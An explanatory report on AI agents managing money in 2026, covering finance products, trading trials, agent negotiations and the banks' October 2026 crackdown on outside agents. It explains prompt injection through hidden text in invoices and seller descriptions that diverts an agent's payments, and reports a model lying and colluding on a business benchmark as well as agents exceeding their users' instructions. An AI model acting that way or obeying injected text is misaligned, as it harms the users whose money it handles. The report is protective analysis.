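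### What the AI agents of 2026 may do

These older systems follow fixed rules, but an AI agent asked to "sort out my bills" works out the steps for itself. The companies that launched such products in 2026 mostly responded to this by limiting what the agents could do.

| Product and launch | What it may see | What it may do | Level of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's finance feature, 15 May | Balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers | Answer questions and make plans; it cannot change anything in an account | See and advise |
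| Scalable Capital's Agentic Investing, 25 August | Holdings, cash, past transactions and market data | Prepare trades and savings plans for approval; it cannot withdraw money | Propose for approval |
| Meta's Muse, 8 September | Balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details | Shop, book travel and send emails, after asking | Propose for approval |
| ChatGPT Wallet, 13 November | The purchase, but not the real card details | Pay shops, with a security check each time | Propose for approval |

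ChatGPT's finance feature opened first to American subscribers on the Pro plan, then on 25 June to those on the cheaper Plus plan, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Users give ChatGPT read-only access to their accounts through Plaid, which connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. They can disconnect an account at any time, and OpenAI then deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything in the chat history stays until they delete it.

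In a sample conversation in the announcement, someone earning $110,000 a year asks for help saving more. ChatGPT suggests spending caps that it says could save about $705 a month, and recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings. The user still has to act on this advice to save that money.

The plan's own figures do not support the savings it counts on. The user spent about $1,620 on dining and drinks between 1 February and 9 May, or roughly $500 a month. A cap of $450 would therefore save about $50 a month, not the $200 in the plan. The same calculation across every category gives a total saving of between $240 and $350 a month. Anyone who set up the transfer would fall at least $150 short each month, unless they already had money to spare. This is a single example from an advertisement, and OpenAI reports that the default model scored 79 out of 100 on its own finance test.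 But at this level of authority the software could not make the transfer itself, so anyone with a calculator could catch the mistake before it cost them anything.

Scalable Capital, an online bank in Munich, lets customers connect ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other assistants to their investment accounts. Its announcement (Scalable Capital, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks how much to save each month to reach €25,000 in ten years at 7% a year (about €145), and has the assistant prepare the order. She then approves the plan, but she can do so without checking whether 7% is a sensible assumption, which matters more than the arithmetic.

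Customers must log in with a second form of identification when they connect an assistant, and again at regular intervals. They can make deposits and withdrawals only in the bank's own app or website. According to Scalable Capital's product page, *Agentic Investing*, customers can also choose between read-only, restricted and full access, but the bank does not review or monitor their agents, and customers bear the risks of investing. That is a fairly weak answer to who is responsible when an agent gets something wrong. The bank also admits that it does not yet know whether the assistants improve returns, according to The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants*.

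American brokers moved slightly earlier. According to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, Interactive Brokers connected Claude to its 4.75 million customer accounts on 1 June, with every order going to a review tab for the customer's approval. PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* calls this arrangement "advisory-only", but an agent that fills in an order is proposing a trade rather than advising on one. A few days before, Robinhood had opened separate accounts in which an agent can trade on its own, so the main limit is how much money the customer puts there. Robinhood's accounts were the clearest case in 2026 of a consumer product that let an AI agent trade without approval for each order.

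Meta's general assistant, Muse, also handles money. Plaid supplies data from the user's accounts, as McGuirk explained in *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (2026), and a separate service called Link generates single-use card numbers for payments. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent asks before "sensitive actions" such as purchases and emails, and keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. It can also fill in forms and negotiate for the user, but Meta is less specific about when it must ask during these tasks. A second program, the Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, so a machine does much of the routine checking, as with Claude Code.

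Muse's usefulness depends on what banks allow. Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) that by October JPMorgan Chase was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, although it still supported data sharing that customers had authorised through services such as Plaid.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet that both lets agents buy things without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, explains the steps. The user adds a card once. When the agent finds something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a stand-in card with its own number,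 security code and expiry date, and it goes to the shop. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user agreed to.

The Wallet and the finance feature have separate permissions, so connecting a bank account does not let ChatGPT spend from it. But a Pro subscriber who turns on both lets one company's software see her finances and gives it a way to spend her money. Her approval of each purchase is then the main barrier between the two.

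That approval may not last. Constantin writes that OpenAI expects users in time to hand purchases over entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods instead. Ortutay and Sweet reported in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (2026) that Visa, one of OpenAI's partners, had already publicly supported agents that pay without human approval. The Wallet would then make purchases within set limits rather than propose them. Direct debits have worked that way for sixty years, but each pays one known company for one known service, while a shopping agent with a monthly budget also chooses the seller.

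### How many people use them?

Meta told investors in October that 10 million people in the United States, equal to about 4% of American adults, had downloaded Muse in 40 days. Shopping was the most common use, and purchases averaged more than $200, as Birch recounts in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026).

However, downloads are a weak measure of delegation, because the app is free for most uses and someone who installs it may never connect a bank account or buy anything. The average purchase is hard to interpret without the number of purchases, and a few large ones can raise it. For example, nine purchases of $30 and one of $1,800 average $207.

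Other companies' numbers have a similar problem, since they mostly count people who could use an agent. Scalable Capital's one million customers and €60 billion are totals for the whole bank, and customers have to switch the feature on. The 4.75 million accounts at Interactive Brokers are those Claude can reach if their owners ask it to. OpenAI says that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and similar topics, which shows a large demand for advice, but it doesn't say how many have connected an account.

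There is also some evidence on the other side. Rick Wurster, the chief executive of Charles Schwab, one of America's largest brokers, said in October that the fastest-growing parts of the industry are those "where there is a person involved". In Schwab's transcript, *Rick Wurster interview on Bloomberg* (2026), he adds that the company grows about three times faster with clients who have their own financial consultant. Schwab sells human advice, so he has a reason to say this, and clients who want a consultant may have more money to invest. He also said that AI prepares Schwab's staff for meetings with clients, so a client who prefers to deal with a person may still be getting a good deal of machine advice.

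Polls suggest that people are willing to accept help from AI but want to stay in charge. In a survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, the Pew Research Center, an independent pollster, found that nearly three-quarters would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day activities. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. The survey came before these products existed, and accepting help with daily activities is a much smaller step than letting a machine move money. According to industry figures from PYMNTS, one consumer in ten uses AI for 27 or more tasks a month, but these heavy users may still pay all their bills themselves.

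### Why people delegate, or refuse

Psychologists have found both distrust of algorithms and a preference for them. The best-known evidence of distrust is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In several of their experiments, people could earn money by accurately predicting how well business students would do. They chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People were less likely to choose the model if they had watched it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, even when they had also seen it do better than they did. They forgave their own mistakes more easily than the model's.

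Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people for an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise. The measure was how far people moved towards the advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

People gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Weight here means how far someone moves their estimate towards the advice. A man who guesses that his heating will cost £1,400 a year, is told £1,800 and settles on £1,600 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. The effect shrank when the alternative was people's own judgement, and professional forecasters largely ignored the algorithm, which made their estimates less accurate.

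The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants mostly had not seen the algorithm fail, while many of Dietvorst's had. This suggests that people will readily take up an automated financial service and drop it after a visible mistake. Direct debits rarely go wrong in a way that anyone notices, but even a good portfolio loses money in some years, and a loss looks like an error. Still, investors may be less sensitive to mistakes than forecasters. In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (2023), Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle had people choose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. They found no sign of aversion to the algorithm, and past returns mattered most.

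Millions of people joined a default pension fund because staying in took no effort, and presumably few of them had any view about the software behind it, so neither attitude explains the pension figures. If banks or apps also turn on AI agents for everybody by default, surveys of people's willingness to delegate will poorly predict how much they end up delegating.

People who do have to choose whether to delegate are more willing to do so if they keep a little control. In a follow-up study published in 2018, Dietvorst and his colleagues let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. These participants were much more willing to use the model, and it hardly mattered whether they could change its forecasts by a lot or only a little. An approval button may work in the same way. It lets the user stop a bad purchase, and it may also make her more comfortable with handing over the shopping,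 even if she almost never presses "no".

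## Are people better off when software manages their money?

Software usually leaves people better off when it does simple jobs they would otherwise neglect, such as moving idle savings or paying a bill on time. There is little evidence so far that AI models can pick investments well, and there is some evidence that people don't notice when their AI agent gets them a worse deal.

### The cost of doing nothing

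Britons hold £327 billion in savings accounts that pay less than 1.5% interest, according to *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?* by the pseudonymous blogger The Investor (2026). That figure may be an update of one that the savings app Spring published in May 2026. Spring used data from the company CACI and counted £338 billion in 51.3 million accounts, according to Professional Paraplanner's *UK adult savings balances earning 1.5% interest or less exceeds £300 billion* (2026).

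Moving £5,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4% raises the interest from £50 to £200 a year before tax. ClearScore's *Choice of savings accounts reaches a record high, according to Moneyfacts* reports that in September 2026 the five best easy-access accounts paid between 4.3% and 5%, while the average paid 2.53%. Several of the best rates included a bonus that ends after six to twelve months, so a saver has to keep switching to keep the gain. Many people don't switch that often. ClearScore's *Is your old savings account paying less than a new one?* cites a survey of 1,096 members of the consumer group Which?, in which 29% had not switched since 2021, and people who join a consumer group probably compare prices more than most.

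Spring's data show that accounts with more than £10,000 hold £284 billion of the idle money, which is evidence against The Investor's guess that most of it consists of small sums. An agent that looked for the best rate would therefore do most for people who already have savings. A person with £300 in the bank would gain £9 a year.

MoneyAge's *Savers risk losing £6.6bn a year in low-interest accounts* reports Moneybox's estimate of the total loss. Moneybox, like Spring, wants savers to switch to it. The £6.6 billion roughly matches the gap between the interest on these accounts and inflation, so savers who found one of the best rates would gain more than that. Regulation can also help savers. Britain's financial regulator now requires banks to show that their savings accounts offer fair value. It said average easy-access rates rose from 1.66% to 2.11% in the year to June 2024, making savers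 about £4 billion a year better off. People who never switched could share in that gain.

Software can also pay bills on time, but automatic payment can cost more than it saves. In *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (2022), Hiroaki Sakaguchi and colleagues studied people who set up an automatic payment of the minimum due on their credit card. The software did as they asked, and they avoided late fees. But they also stopped thinking about the debt and stopped making occasional larger payments, and the extra interest came to considerably more than the fees. A late fee might be £12, while £1,000 left on a card at 25% costs about £250 a year.

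People who pick their own shares often trade too much. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean examined 66,465 households with accounts at an American broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%, and trading costs explained most of the gap. A service that buys index funds and rebalances them occasionally avoids most of those costs.

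### Default pensions and robo-advisers

Automatic enrolment in pensions shows that defaults can achieve a lot but are easy to overestimate. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, automatic enrolment sharply raised membership of the pension plan. But the default put only 3% of pay into a money market fund, a very safe investment with low returns. Some of the new staff who kept the default would probably have saved more if they had needed to choose for themselves.

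In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi and colleagues found that the long-run gains are smaller than early studies implied. They examined nine American plans and took into account that workers change jobs, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and that many take their savings out when they leave. They estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by about 0.6% of income in the long run, and that automatic yearly increases in contributions add another 0.3%. For someone earning $50,000, 0.6% is $300 a year, which would grow to about $36,000 over 40 years at 5%. That is a worthwhile gain, but much smaller than the jump in membership suggests.

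*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), the best-known study of robo-advice, found that some customers gained and others did not. Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied a large Indian broker's tool that calculated a better mix of shares for each customer and proposed the trades. Customers who had owned shares in fewer than five companies ended up with more varied holdings, smaller swings in value and better returns. Those who had already owned shares in more than ten traded more, but their holdings barely became more varied and their returns did not improve.

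The tool also reduced some common mistakes among both groups, such as selling winning shares too early and holding losing ones too long. Customers logged in more often after adopting it, unlike the people psychologists have found to become complacent when supervising machines. This may be because customers had to decide whether to approve the trades it proposed. A pension fund that requires no decisions from its members does not have this effect.

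### Can AI models pick investments?

Chatbots have made some basic mistakes when giving financial advice. In November 2025, Which? asked several of them how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The allowance for these British tax-free savings accounts is £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed out the error. The faulty savings plan in OpenAI's announcement of May 2026 suggests that newer models still make such mistakes.

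The results from trading are worse. Nof1, an American AI company, ran two contests called Alpha Arena, in which models traded real money without human help. ThinkAdvisor (2026) and Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describe the results. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on ten newer models that traded mainly currencies at live prices. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues' *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers thousands of agents on their own company's platforms, including a tournament called DX Terminal Pro.

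| Trial | Dates | Models | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first contest | October to November 2025 | Six, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $10,000 each, in cryptocurrency contracts | Two made money |
| Alpha Arena, second contest | November to December 2025 | Eight, including Grok 4.20 | $10,000 in each of four rounds, in tokens that track American technology shares | 6 of 32 accounts made money, and the total fell by about a third |
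| DX Terminal Pro | February to March 2026 | 3,505 agents running one Qwen model | Customers' own cryptocurrency | 16.2% ended in profit |
| HKU's test | Six weeks from April 2026 | Ten, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | $100,000 each | From a gain of about 10% to a loss of 15% |

Reports of the first Alpha Arena contest differ on how much the losing models lost. Sina reports that Claude lost 31%, while ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives 42%. Both sets of figures imply that the six models together lost between 28% and 30%.

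Anyone would have struggled to make money in some of these markets. DX Terminal Pro's agents traded "memecoins", tokens that mostly began as jokes, and paid a fee of 2.3% on every trade, so a token had to rise by nearly 5% for an agent to break even after buying and selling it. The same company later ran a group of agents with mostly pretend money on an ordinary cryptocurrency exchange, where fees were far lower. Over one week in August 2026, 15% of its active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on that exchange.

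The models often repeated the mistakes of human investors. Under identical instructions in Alpha Arena's second contest, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and finished first, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. But Qwen had won the first contest with 43 trades, and an earlier Grok had lost heavily, so results in one contest were a poor guide to the next. In HKU's test, trading more did not improve returns either. Barton and colleagues found that agents in the later fleet typically borrowed enough to make their bets five times larger, whether the market was calm or volatile.

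A rising account doesn't prove skill, because almost anyone who holds shares makes money when the market goes up. The usual way to separate the two is to estimate this equation:

Return above cash = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + chance

Each β measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the whole market, small companies, fast-growing companies or shares that have recently risen. α (alpha) is the average return left after accounting for these influences, and represents the return from choosing well. Between 2 January and 11 November 2026, a fund tracking large American companies rose 12.1%, so an agent that kept 80% of its money in that fund would have made nearly 10% without choosing any shares.

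*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied this equation to 91 simulated runs in which six models traded American shares. The runs covered the rising market of 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. No run had an alpha statistically distinguishable from zero, and in the typical run the broad influences accounted for 78% of the return. Compared with a random share from the same industry, the average choice ranked at the 54th percentile, where chance would give the 50th. In tests with two of the models, the agents did just as well without news headlines.

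Wang also found that two runs of the same model, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each depends heavily on chance. Tests on past markets are also flawed because models have memorized them. When Wang gave one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, no data, its answers about whether shares had risen or fallen in 2022 were still correct about 75% of the time. All six models were small or medium-sized, so stronger ones might do better.

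Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their system gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But the account held pretend money, ran on fixed backup rules instead of live AI judgements, and suffered a bigger fall than the fund during that period. The rules favoured shares that had been rising. Similarly, a simple trend-following rule made more money than every AI agent in Wang's tests.

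AI agents are much better at carrying out a rule than at finding a profitable one. Wang added a sentence telling GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain. The agent cut its shareholdings by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons, and the largest fall in its portfolio's value shrank by 9.4 points. Vaguer safeguards work less well. Barton and colleagues' agents often calculated how far a price could move before the exchange would forcibly close their position, but still bet the same amount.

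Most professional fund managers also fail to beat the market, so none of this makes AI unusually bad at investing. The sensible comparison is with an index fund, which costs very little and takes no skill at picking investments. The models are better suited to narrower financial tasks. In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor.

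### Can AI models run a business?

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The shopkeeper, "Claudius", ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lost money. The Decoder reported that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. According to Anthropic, Claudius also did not take a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

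In the next phase, Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had better tools for keeping track of customers. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but it changed the models and the tools at around the same time, so it is hard to tell which helped more. Customers could still manipulate the agent. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, journalists persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

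Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, has since put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café did brisk business in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), though some of the early customers may have come partly for the novelty. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a visit in September, when the San Francisco shop had no customers and had lost a lot of money.

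Progress is clearer in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year. When the test came out in November 2025, the leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, finished with about $5,500 on average. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182.

Claude Opus 5 made some of its money by lying and colluding with competitors, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in LampLighter's *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026). The imaginary owner got richer, but everyone who dealt with the business was worse off. A person whose agent is negotiating with one like that would want to know whether their own agent is equally determined and really working for them.

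### Whose interest does the agent serve?

An agent's maker may earn money from sellers as well as from users, through a commission on each sale or a fee for a better place in the agent's recommendations. These payments give the maker a reason to steer users towards products whose sellers pay more.

Suppose a saver with £5,000 in an account paying 1% asks an agent to find her a better one. One bank pays 4.3% and offers the agent's maker no commission, while another pays 3.8% and offers a £30 commission. If the agent recommends the second bank and she switches, she earns £190 a year, which is £140 more than before. She will probably be pleased, although she could have earned another £25 a year at the first bank. Advice can leave people better off than doing nothing but worse off than they could have been, and they have no reason to complain if they never see the better offer.

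In 2022 Schwab paid $187 million to settle charges by America's securities regulator over its robo-adviser, without admitting or denying them. The robo-adviser charged no fee for advice but kept part of each customer's money in cash. According to the regulator, Schwab told customers that it set the amount by a disciplined investment method, when its own analysis showed that so much cash would lower their returns in most market conditions. Schwab's bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid customers. Customers could see how much cash they held, but they needed some knowledge of portfolio theory to work out that it was too much, and why.

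Human advisers have similar conflicts of interest, which is why Britain banned commission on new investment advice at the end of 2012. Steering may be harder to spot with an AI agent, because it can present a single recommendation in the middle of a friendly conversation, whereas a comparison website at least displays the rival products. If the agent is free, its provider has to earn money from somebody other than the user. A flat fee paid by the user removes much of the incentive to steer.

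### When agents bargain with each other

An agent can also serve its user badly without any conflict of interest, simply by shopping or negotiating poorly. Microsoft researchers tested this in a simulated market, with AI agents acting for customers and for businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had up to 100 customers' agents order meals or building work from up to 300 businesses. They scored each purchase with a simple formula:

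Benefit to the customer = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to her, which the researchers set at twice its average price. F is 1 if she gets everything she asked for and 0 if anything is missing, and P is the price. If a meal usually costs $20, V is $40, so an agent that finds it for $18 with the live music she wanted leaves her $22 better off. If the agent forgets the music, she is $18 worse off.

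When given the three best matches for each request, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

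All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The bias does no harm if the offers are equally good, but otherwise it rewards businesses for replying quickly instead of charging less, much as paid placement rewards them for their advertising budgets.

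Businesses could also cheat, for example by inventing awards or hiding commands for the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tricks almost entirely, but the hidden commands often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two smaller models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the customers were imaginary.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then haggled in an online market with no human involvement and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one deal, an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

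The company secretly ran three more copies of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one. On average, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

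People with the weaker agent, Haiku, got worse terms and mostly did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a scale where 4 was perfectly balanced, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people were represented once by each model across the two mixed markets. Without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

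This result is more worrying than the earlier model of a woman who stops checking her agent's choices, because in that model checking reveals a bad choice. These participants saw all their results side by side and still could not reliably pick out the better agent, because a price of $38 for a broken bicycle looks reasonable on its own. The sums were small and the participants all worked for the same company, so people may examine a mortgage more carefully, although a mortgage is also harder to judge than a bicycle.

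### Which jobs are worth handing over?

The evidence favours delegating jobs in which a good result is easy to recognise. These include moving idle cash from an account paying 1% interest to one paying 4%, if the money stays in insured accounts in the saver's own name. Paying card balances in full and rebalancing a portfolio to a chosen mix also qualify. Shopping and bargaining are reasonable jobs for an agent if its user can compare the result with prices elsewhere. The trading trials do not support letting an AI model freely choose investments with money its owner cannot afford to lose.

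Skill at investing takes far longer to detect than any of these trials lasted. If an agent beats the market by α a year on average, and its results vary around the market's by σ, the number of years needed to tell its skill from luck is roughly:

T = (2σ ÷ α)²

With a σ of 10%, it would take about 100 years of results to show that an agent has a true advantage of 2% a year. A two-week contest could reveal only an advantage of at least about 100% a year. Short-term losses are equally inconclusive, so Alpha Arena doesn't prove that its models will always lose money, though their trading costs would have recurred in any market.

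Short trials also provide little evidence about rare but serious mistakes. If an agent makes 300 payments without a serious mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a household that makes 100 payments a year could average one serious mistake a year. A trial also can't show what an agent will recommend after its maker replaces the model or signs a deal with a bank.

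Some effects appear only after people have used a system for years. Madrian and Shea published their striking results on automatic enrolment in 2001, but Choi and colleagues did not show until 2024 how much of the gain disappears as people change jobs and spend their savings.

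## What happens when an AI agent acts on an account without clear permission?

When an AI agent makes a payment, the bank often cannot tell whether its customer wanted it, and an American customer who gave the agent a password will usually bear the loss. In autumn 2026, several large American banks responded by blocking outside agents from customers' accounts or limiting them to read-only access. Engineers have designed safer arrangements in which an agent carries a signed statement of what its user allows. These can limit the damage from a confused or hijacked agent, but they cannot ensure that the agent understood its user.

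### The events of October 2026

On 13 October, five weeks after Meta launched its Muse agent, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let in just any outside agent. "You don't want rogue agents," he said, according to Hong. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that JPMorgan was building its own tools to protect customers and would keep agents out until they were ready.

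The next day Bank of America told CNBC it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It wanted a human to approve any transfer out of an account, and it worried that customers might be unable to trace money an agent had moved. Citi also said it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions.

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a story on the news site Axios, that major banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts, and that some agents had tried to act in ways that seemed independent of their users' instructions. Some had contacted call centres. Bank executives called the situation horrifying, and Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents.

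"Unauthorised" is misleading here. Mills explains that the customer had generally given the agent permission and a password. This was nothing like a burglary, though the agent lacked the bank's permission and the arrangement broke most banks' rules.

The evidence that agents acted on their own is much weaker. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) attributes it to unnamed people and describes no particular account, payment or loss. The article also quotes a Morgan Stanley spokesperson, who said the bank had not seen any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", and Schwab's Rick Wurster, who receives a daily count of the agents his company blocks and said "it's not many".

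Mills's sources also said that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. Those banks therefore cannot know that an agent acted independently. If a customer told an agent to get a fee refunded and it phoned the call centre, the customer might be pleased, but the bank would see unusual automated activity.

The banks still had reason to worry. AI companies have disclosed cases in which their own agents exceeded instructions, and criminals use agents too. Hong cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, about a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 card records. But those agents were apparently doing what the criminals wanted. The October reports are good evidence that banks no longer knew who was operating some of their customers' accounts, but they do little to show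 that agents had begun moving money for purposes of their own.

### Four cases that look alike

Suppose a man in Ohio gives an agent his bank password and tells it to pay his electricity bill, which is $140. Four things could happen:

- *The agent does as he told it.* It pays the supplier $140.
- *It misreads the instruction or the bill.* It finds last winter's bill and pays $410.
- *It goes beyond the instruction.* It pays the bill, works out that he could save money elsewhere, and spends $90 on joining a cheaper supplier.
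- *Somebody hijacks it.* A fake bill in his email contains text that redirects the agent, which sends $140 to a thief.

In each case the bank sees the correct password and then an ordinary payment. The man's instruction is in a chat with a different company. When a banking conference discussed the problem in November, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) noted that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

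Even after reading the chat, the bank might struggle to tell whether the man had given permission. If he had written "sort out my electricity", that would arguably have included joining a cheaper supplier. He also has a reason to blame the agent for any purchase he later regrets.

People sometimes catch an AI agent's misreading because the result is absurd. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) gives the example of an AI system that ordered 260 chicken nuggets from a restaurant kitchen, where the staff could see the mistake. The firm asks what would happen if another AI agent were running the kitchen and charging the customer. A $410 electricity bill is also much easier to miss than 260 nuggets.

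Banks could try to detect agents by how they type and click, but an article in the trade magazine Digital Transactions reports that the banks its author works with cannot reliably tell an agent from a person. Even a good detector would cause trouble while agents are rare. Suppose that one login in 1,000 comes from an agent, and that the detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. Out of 100,000 logins, it would flag 95 agents and 999 people:

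Share of flagged logins that are agents = 95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

The bank would lock out about ten people for every agent. Even a perfect detector would reveal only that an agent was present, so it would not distinguish the man's $140 payment from the thief's.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, advises organisations to treat a successful login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a human performed the action. Some agents identify themselves, but others work inside the customer's own browser or phone, where a bank may receive exactly the signals it would get from the customer.

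### How hidden text can hijack an agent

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but the design doesn't guarantee this. An attacker can therefore put instructions in something the agent is likely to read, such as an email, a product description or an invoice, a technique called prompt injection. The text might be white on a white page, so that a person wouldn't notice it. If the agent treats it as part of its task, it may send money or information to the attacker.

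Newer models resist these attacks better, as Microsoft's researchers found in their simulated market, but an attacker can keep trying at little cost. If an agent resists 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each malicious message has a 1% chance of fooling an AI agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. An error rate that would be excellent for a bookkeeper may therefore be far too high for software that reads any message a stranger sends.

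Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, has argued that the danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. A household finance agent that reads email can easily do all three.

Attackers don't always need hidden text. The consultancy Deloitte describes a social network for AI agents that left its database unsecured, exposing data that hackers could have used to impersonate or manipulate other people's agents. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a theft that the FBI blamed on North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* that the hijacking was the only new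 part of the attack. Binance had installed the tool itself, so a ban on customers' agents would not have kept it out.

### Read-only access as a compromise

Mills reports that most banks have allowed read-only access for agents or are moving towards it. They already give budgeting apps such as Quicken this access. Usually, the customer logs in on the bank's own page and agrees to share certain data, and the bank gives the app a read-only digital key. The app never receives the password, and the customer can cancel the key without changing the password.

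Giving an agent a read-only key is clearly better than handing over a password, which lets it do almost anything the customer can. An agent that misreads something will give bad advice, but it cannot use the key to make a payment. A hijacked agent could still leak the man's balances and the names of companies he pays, and a thief who knows that his electricity bill is $140 and due on Thursday can write a convincing fake bill.

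The compromise also prevents useful transfers. The agent can tell the man that his savings would earn more elsewhere, but he has to move them himself, and people often don't get round to it.

### Who bears the loss?

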